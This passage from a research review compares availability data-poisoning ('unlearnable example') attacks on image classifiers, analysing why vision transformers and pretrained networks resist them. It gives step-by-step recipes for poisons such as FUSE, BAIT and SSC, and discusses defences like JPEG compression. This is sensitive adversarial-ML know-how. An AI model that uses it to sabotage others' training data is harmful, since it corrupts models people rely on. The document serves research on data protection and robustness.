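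A poison that made images harder for every possible classifier would remove the need to choose a surrogate at all. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, pursue this by raising the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

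They estimate this quantity from the similarity between images, without training a surrogate, and adjust the images to increase the estimate. They prove that sufficiently small steps never lower it. But the proof concerns the Bayes error of the perturbed images, and the victim is tested on clean ones. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a transformer, or any other network, will fail on the clean images.

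### Do transformers ignore fine detail?

Self-attention computes weighted averages of patch vectors, which tends to smooth out rapid variation. A transformer might therefore rely less than a convolutional network on high frequencies, which carry an image's fine detail. If many poisons have their signal in those frequencies, this difference would explain why transformers resist them.

Autoregressive noise is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It is a fine texture that even light JPEG compression disrupts, yet it greatly reduces a transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

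Cai and colleagues provide a more direct test by removing high frequencies from the poisoned images before training. Their synthetic separable perturbations are the most useful case because they are made without a surrogate and so don't depend on the victim's architecture. Filtering raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.5% to 54.2% and the transformer's from 16.2% to 52.0%. After adjustment for clean accuracy under the same filter, the retained share rose from 4% to 55% for the ResNet-18 and from 10% to 75% for the transformer. If the transformer had already not been using high frequencies, removing them should have made less difference.

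The synthetic result is odd because flat blocks eight pixels wide have most of their energy in low frequencies. Networks may detect the sharp edges between the blocks, which the filter blurs.

Cai and colleagues designed their own poison, FUSE, to work at all frequencies. They train a small network to generate the perturbations, with a surrogate to judge them, as follows:

1. Add a perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel value to the image.
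2. Convert the result to frequencies, delete a randomly chosen band and convert it back to an image.
3. Adjust the generator so that the surrogate still predicts the correct label from what remains.
4. Reward perturbations that spread their energy over many frequencies, and encourage the low and high frequencies to produce the same prediction.

With a ResNet-18 surrogate, FUSE reduces the transformer to 10.9% accuracy, which is close to guessing. FUSE randomly deletes frequency bands to spread the poison across frequencies, but the researchers tested this step only on a ResNet-18, so their test doesn't show whether it helps the poison transfer to transformers. Without the step, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 10.1% to 57.4% on filtered images, but only from 9.4% to 11.1% on unfiltered ones. The deletion therefore makes the poison resist filtering and may have little to do with transfer.

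### Patches and shared filters

Another possible explanation is that transformers partly lack the local filters that detect many poisons. Their design still includes some local filtering, because the layer that turns patches into vectors applies the same weights to every patch. This makes it equivalent to a convolution that moves four pixels at a time instead of one.

A patch four pixels wide is also large enough to contain the three-by-three filter that cancels autoregressive noise. The filter fits into each patch in four positions, so the 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 image give 256 positions, 28% of the 900 available to a convolutional layer. The transformer's first layer could therefore compute the response that identifies an autoregressive rule, but only at those 256 positions. Later layers would have to check which class's responses are close to zero across many patches.

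This is an inference from the architecture, not an observation of what trained transformers compute. It fits the results for fully connected networks, which have separate weights for every pixel and lose no accuracy to autoregressive noise. A transformer with two-pixel patches would test it. The first layer couldn't contain a three-by-three filter, so autoregressive noise should be less effective unless later layers can reconstruct the relation between neighbouring pixels.

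Results from two other architectures suggest that neither the use of patches nor the loss of local processing explains weak transfer on its own. Cai and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, which divides images into patches but has no self-attention, and Swin-T, a transformer that limits attention to small windows. Error-minimizing noise from a ResNet-18 left MLP-Mixer with 11.7% accuracy, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary transformer. TUE left Swin-T with 49.8%, compared with 26.3% for the ordinary transformer. Swin-T processes images more locally, so it should have been easier to poison if the loss of local processing caused the resistance. The paper gives no clean accuracy for MLP-Mixer or Swin-T, so part of these differences may reflect how well each network learns CIFAR-10.

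### Why separable random noise weakens

Class-wise random noise is weak against a transformer even though it remains linearly separable when added to the photographs. Random crops are one likely cause, because they shift the image while the transformer's patch grid stays fixed. Only 9 of the 81 possible shifts keep the noise aligned with the grid. The others cut the pattern into different patches, which the transformer has to learn separately.

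Convolutional filters avoid this problem because they usually move one pixel at a time. Large flat regions also avoid it, because with four regions, at least 49 of the 64 patches remain a single flat tint after any shift, ignoring the border that the crop adds. This would explain why the four-region pattern left the transformer with 15.0% accuracy in 2023, while random noise with the same 8/255 budget left it with 29.7%.

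VGG-19 and EfficientNet are convolutional and resisted random noise even better than the transformer did in 2022, so the patch grid can't be the whole explanation. The training recipe may matter as much as the architecture. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Its average accuracy was 33.4% with random noise (standard deviation 31.2 points) and 12.2% with autoregressive noise (standard deviation 1.2 points). The large spread for random noise would make sense if the poison had largely failed in about two of the nine runs, but the paper doesn't list individual runs.

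Every architecture in the 2022 comparison was trained with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.1 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Practitioners usually train transformers with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, so these settings may have suited the transformer poorly. But slow or incomplete training doesn't explain the transformer's resistance in general. Zhu and colleagues trained their transformer for more than three times as long as the 2023 one, and it retained more accuracy with autoregressive noise and NTGA but less with error-maximizing noise.

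At the larger budget, the transformer learns the random pattern. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also projected a linear classifier's weight directions out of the training images before training the transformer. This raised its accuracy with random noise from 29.7% to 73.1%, close to the 74.1% it reached when trained on clean images treated the same way. The transformer was therefore relying on a pattern that a linear classifier can find, and the smaller budget in 2022 probably made the pattern too weak for the transformer to rely on.

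### What the transformer's features contain

A transformer also learns more from poisoned images than its test accuracy suggests. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained its final layer on 5,000 clean images, the best accuracy for each of the eleven poisons ranged from 44.9% for class-wise error-minimizing noise to 69.0% for error-maximizing noise. By comparison, a transformer with random weights reached 37.4%.

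With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, the transformer reached 49.6% after retraining and the ResNet-18 reached 39.6%, although their original test accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The transformer's features were better than the ResNet-18's for nine of the eleven poisons, despite its lower accuracy on clean data. The exceptions were error-maximizing noise, where the two were nearly equal, and class-wise random noise, where the ResNet-18 reached 66.8% and the transformer 55.6%. The transformer's results for autoregressive noise and NTGA are both exactly 60.53%, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

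One possible reason is that the transformer learns the added pattern more slowly, which leaves more time for the photographs to shape its features. Another is that learning the pattern also produces general detectors for colour and texture, which random weights lack. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a transformer on the perturbations alone and then retraining its final layer on clean photographs.

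These features have limited practical value to a victim who trains from scratch. In the 2022 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained only on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, reached 81.0% accuracy. That is 12 points above the best result from retraining a poisoned transformer with the same number of clean images.

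## Pretrained networks fine-tuned on poisoned data

A network with random weights has to learn the features of the photographs and the added pattern at the same time. But one pretrained on ImageNet already has features that distinguish dogs from ships when fine-tuning begins. If a poison works because the network learns the pattern first, pretraining should weaken it. The surrogate account also predicts some weakening, since a pretrained victim may not share the surrogate's features, but it implies that making the poison with a surrogate that had the same pretraining should restore the effect.

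### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose the victim trains only a new final layer, with all its weights starting at zero and $K$ equally common classes. As with the linear classifier on pixels, the first gradient step over the whole training set gives

$$w_c=\frac{\eta}{K}\Big[(m_c-\bar m)+(u_c-\bar u)\Big].$$

Here $m_c$ is the average of the network's features over the clean images of class $c$, and $u_c$ is the average change that the perturbations make to those features. The bars denote averages over all classes. The first bracket is a much better guide to the class in pretrained features than in raw pixels, because pretrained features already place pictures of dogs close together and far from pictures of ships. The second bracket may be small, because nothing in pretraining rewarded the network for responding to the pattern.

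Once the network can use the photographs' natural features to classify them correctly with a large margin, gradient starvation leaves little training signal for learning the poison pattern. But if the victim trains every layer, the network can still learn to amplify the pattern, so the poison may keep some of its effect.

### The same architectures with random and pretrained weights

Li and colleagues tested six existing poisons and a new one, BAIT, in *When Priors Backfire*. They fine-tuned all layers of four ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-11 and DenseNet-121) with a learning rate of 0.001. Each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The 14A poison comes from a generator built using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

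| Training data | ResNet-18, random | ResNet-18, pretrained | Four networks, random | Four networks, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.1 | – | 86.5 |
| TUE | 10.7 | 82.7 | 13.3 | 85.6 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.2 | 74.5 | 32.5 | 71.0 |
| 14A | 41.3 | 65.7 | 38.8 | 66.1 |
| Error-minimizing | 16.4 | 61.8 | 15.4 | 65.9 |
| Synthetic separable | 13.5 | 54.2 | 16.0 | 59.4 |
| GUE | 13.3 | 23.2 | 16.0 | 53.2 |
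| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 | 10.1 | 17.9 |

Pretraining raised accuracy for every combination of poison and network. TUE became almost harmless. The synthetic blocks, which need no surrogate, remained more effective than four of the five older poisons that use one. But the blocks still left the victim networks with most of their accuracy, so a linearly separable pattern can do limited harm to a pretrained network.

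The comparison may not fully isolate the effect of pretraining. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 usually reaches about 95%, so 84.1% is low for a pretrained one. The standard ImageNet version of the network shrinks its input early, which would discard detail from 32-pixel images and perhaps part of the poison. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the weights matter. They replaced the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily.

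How much pretraining helps seems to depend on what the network learned from it. Error-minimizing noise barely affected a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (55.5%, against 55.7% with clean data), but it lowered accuracy on SVHN from 91.0% to 37.6%. SVHN consists of house numbers, which look little like the photographs in ImageNet. In another test, Li and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 networks on either CIFAR-100 or SVHN, then fine-tuned them on poisoned CIFAR-10. With the synthetic blocks, accuracy was 60.6% after CIFAR-100 pretraining and 38.5% after SVHN pretraining. With TUE, it was 82.3% and 49.0%. Accuracy was lower after SVHN pretraining for all six poisons in this test. The pattern was less consistent on poisoned CIFAR-100, where error-minimizing noise gave the opposite result. The paper gives no clean accuracy for these networks, so part of each gap may come from weaker learning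 in general.

### Freezing some or all of the pretrained layers

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, tested error-minimizing noise on networks pretrained with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with accuracy for clean training data in brackets.

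| Network and pretraining data | Random weights | Pretrained, all layers trained | Pretrained, only final layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.9 (94.8) | 68.8 (95.2) | 82.2 (89.7) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18.9 (94.4) | 66.1 (95.1) | 85.2 (93.0) |

This ResNet-18 was adapted to small images, so shrinking of the image in the early layers can't explain its resistance. With every layer trainable, the two networks kept 69% and 66% of their above-chance accuracy. Li and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18 kept 70% with the same kind of noise, which is close given how different the pretraining was.

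The last column is a problem for the surrogate account. Lu and colleagues computed the error-minimizing noise in that column using the victim's own frozen features, so the surrogate and the victim shared every feature, yet accuracy fell by less than eight points. Shared features are therefore not enough to make error-minimizing noise effective.

Some poisons still work when the pretrained layers are frozen. *CUDA* (2023), the paper that introduced class-wise blurring, reports that a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 42.4% test accuracy when all its layers were fine-tuned on blurred CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.2% when they were fine-tuned on clean ones. Training only the final layer on the blurred images gave 48.2%. Blurring changes the images much more than an 8/255 perturbation does, and pretrained features probably respond to it because ordinary photographs also vary in sharpness.

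Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026, *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*) froze different parts of a pretrained ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training data | Random weights | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.4 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Error-minimizing | 18.5 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 64.9 |
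| NTGA | 11.8 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 67.1 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.3 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 45.8 |
| Autoregressive | 13.9 | 12.4 | 33.6 | 79.3 |

The paper describes the first column as training with no frozen layers, but the column's figures for poisoned data are identical to the paper's results for random weights. The paper therefore has no separate result for a fully fine-tuned network, and the evidence for that case comes from Li and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues.

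Autoregressive noise gives the clearest result. It poisons a pretrained network as effectively as one trained from scratch if fine-tuning can change the early layers, because those layers can then learn the small filters that cancel the noise. The poison nearly fails if the first two blocks are frozen with their ImageNet filters. Whether the noise counts as simple therefore depends on which weights the network can adjust.

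Wang and colleagues explain these results as semantic filtering, in which early pretrained layers pass on the structure of natural images and suppress other signals. They measure how strongly a perturbation changes a layer's features $\Phi$ with the perturbation transfer rate:

$$\mathrm{PTR}=\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2}{\|\Phi(x)\|_2}$$

In networks trained from scratch on poisoned data, this rate grew from layer to layer. When the early layers were frozen, it stayed low, and the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two blocks. The researchers attribute this to the perturbations having a larger share of their energy in high frequencies, or fine detail, than photographs do.

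To test the explanation, the researchers pretrained networks with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which pushed those layers to extract features useful for recognizing objects. As they increased the weight of this objective from 1 to 7, a victim's accuracy on error-minimizing noise rose from 66.5% to 80.6%. Filtering could explain this rise, but a simpler explanation could also account for it. Better early features give the later layers more information about the photograph, so the head start grows even if the filtering doesn't change.

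### Transformer architecture or pretraining?

Li and colleagues also made poisons with a ResNet-18 surrogate and tested them on seven pretrained victim networks, including three transformers (Tiny-ViT, Swin-T and ViT-B/16). They report that the transformers were more resilient, with accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 for TUE and above 80% on CIFAR-100 for GUE. But pretrained convolutional networks also resisted these two poisons. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 85.7% on TUE, only 0.8 points below its accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the four pretrained convolutional networks kept between 87% and 97% of their above-chance accuracy with GUE.

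TUE allows a rough comparison in which one factor changes at a time. The table shows clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The random-weight transformer result comes from Cai and colleagues, and the rest from Li and colleagues.

| Victim | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| Transformer | 26.3 | above 90 |

Changing the architecture but still training from random weights adds about 16 points. Pretraining adds 72 points for the ResNet and more than 60 for the transformer. The transformers in the two papers aren't identical, but the gap between 16 and 60 points is too large for that to matter much.

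Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the last block and the pooling layer of a CLIP ResNet, a pretrained convolutional network, on poisoned CIFAR-10. The network classified 79.2% of the test images correctly before fine-tuning and 90.5% after fine-tuning on clean data. Accuracy was 90.2% with error-minimizing noise, 90.4% with the synthetic blocks and 90.5% with TUE. Their own poison, FUSE, reduces a transformer trained from scratch almost to chance, but the CLIP network fine-tuned on it still reached 86.2%, seven points higher than before fine-tuning.

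Lu and colleagues compared two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, that had been pretrained on ImageNet with the same contrastive method. They froze both networks and trained new final layers. The poisoner knew the victim's features and added harmful images to a clean training set instead of perturbing every image, so the experiment did not test transfer. When the added images equalled 3% of the training set and had to resemble real photographs, accuracy fell by 4.4 points for the ResNet and 4.3 for the ViT. When there were as many added images as clean ones, it fell by 17.0 and 17.7 points. The ViT was more accurate on clean data (98.9% against 93.0%) but no harder to poison.

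Research on natural shortcuts suggests that the effect of architecture can reverse depending on the pretraining. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually predicts the type of bird. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. A small transformer scored 85.5% and a ResNet of similar size 75.1% after pretraining on the 12.8 million images of ImageNet-21k. After pretraining on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet-1k, the same transformer design scored 46.7% and the ResNet 63.5%. Data augmentation also differed between the two transformers, so the amount of data may not explain the whole change.

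The Waterbirds dataset includes some images of waterbirds on land, and Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' success to learning from such counterexamples. A fully poisoned dataset has no counterexamples, so the study's accuracy figures don't carry over to poisons. The study does show that pretraining can determine which architecture relies less on a shortcut.

### How BAIT ties patterns to the wrong labels

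BAIT stands for "binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets". Its procedure is:

1. A small generator network produces a perturbation for each image. Average these within each class to get one pattern per class, with a limit of 8/255.
2. Copy an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 and take one training step on images that carry their own class's pattern and correct label. This imitates what a victim will do.
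3. Put a different class's pattern on each photograph, for example the frog pattern on a dog. Adjust the generator so that the updated copy is more likely to answer "frog".
4. Take a training step with the original surrogate on correctly labelled images that carry the new patterns, and repeat.
5. At the end, release each photograph with its own class's pattern and its correct label.

For classes $i\neq j$, the objective is

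$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big),\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big),$$

where $x^i$ is an image of class $i$, $\delta^j$ is the pattern for class $j$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The wrong labels exist only while the poisoner is designing the patterns.

A two-class example shows why the wrong labels help. Suppose the surrogate's pretrained features score a dog photograph 5 higher for "dog" than for "frog", and the pattern adds $s$ to the score of its own class. Error-minimizing noise puts the dog pattern on the dog, so the margin is $5+s$. With the logistic loss, the slope at $s=0$ is about 0.0067. The loss is already low without the pattern, so the poisoner gets almost no signal for improving it. BAIT puts the frog pattern on the dog, so the margin for "frog" is $-5+s$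 and the slope is about 0.993, or 148 times as large. The loss stays high until the pattern outweighs the photograph's own features. This would also explain why Lu and colleagues' error-minimizing noise did so little, even though they computed it with the victim's own features.

BAIT sets the wrong target class in three stages, using first the class to which the surrogate assigns the highest probability, then a random one, and finally the one with the lowest probability. A pretrained ResNet-18 victim reached 23.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the first stage, 20.6% after the second and 14.4% after the third. Each stage also adds 30 epochs of optimization, so the drop in accuracy may not come entirely from harder targets.

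BAIT restores most of the poisoning effect on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the four pretrained convolutional networks score between 11.6% and 22.1%. On CIFAR-100 they reach 20.8–28.0%, keeping 36–45% of their above-chance accuracy. BAIT also clearly outperformed the older poisons on the pretrained transformers. JPEG compression at quality 10 counteracts BAIT, raising a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.1%. Leaving a tenth of the images clean also counteracts it, raising accuracy to 71.9%, slightly more than the 67.6% from training on the clean tenth alone.

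### How channel-level semantic perturbations get past frozen layers

Wang and colleagues designed Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC) to make the noise look natural to the early layers. It compares two networks by their Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of a layer's channels responds together and so describe texture. In the inner loop, the surrogate trains on perturbed images, with a penalty if its early Gram matrices differ from those that a frozen reference network produces on the clean originals. The outer loop then adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's classification loss. The penalty acts on the surrogate's weights, so it shapes the noise only indirectly.

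The researchers tested SSC on pretrained networks with their first layers frozen. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on the poisoned data reached 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.9% under the strongest of seven earlier methods and 12.3% when SSC was used against a network with random initial weights. Noise made with a ResNet-18 also worked on other pretrained convolutional networks, limiting a DenseNet-121 to 28.0%, a ResNet-50 to 35.4% and a VGG-11 to 42.2%. The researchers didn't test transformers.

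### Simpler patterns or surrogate features?

BAIT harms pretrained networks much more than the synthetic blocks do. Both poisons are simple, and BAIT's single fixed pattern per class is about as simple as a poison can be, so its advantage must come from which patterns it selects.

The selection doesn't seem to need pretrained surrogate features to work. When Li and colleagues started BAIT's surrogate from random weights, a pretrained ResNet-18 victim reached only 22.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.8% when the surrogate was pretrained. Even the pretrained surrogate lost most of its ability to classify clean images while they optimized the patterns. Giving older methods a pretrained surrogate had mixed results on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 56.1% with robust error-minimizing noise, but only from 61.8% to 59.8% with ordinary error-minimizing noise, and it didn't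 change with TUE.

BAIT's success therefore favours a modified shortcut account, in which the pattern must both predict the label and outweigh the photograph features that the victim already has. In effect, BAIT uses the test of moving perturbations onto other photographs as a training objective. Li and colleagues found the patterns with a deep surrogate and didn't try a linear one, so it remains unclear how much the deep network contributes.

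SSC depends more on learned features, because its noise has to suit the early layers of a pretrained network. Wang and colleagues also found direct evidence that the exact features can matter. They made noise with a pretrained surrogate and tested it on victims with the same architecture. The best version reduced accuracy to 28% when the victim started from the surrogate's ImageNet weights, but accuracy was 45% or higher when the victim started from other weights. The surrogate account explains this difference better than simplicity does, since the noise and architecture were the same in both cases.

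Researchers could test the revised shortcut account by measuring the perturbation transfer rate on a victim's pretrained weights before fine-tuning. If a pattern's strength relative to existing features determines how much damage it does, the most damaging poisons should be those that shift those features consistently within each class, whether or not they were generated using a surrogate.
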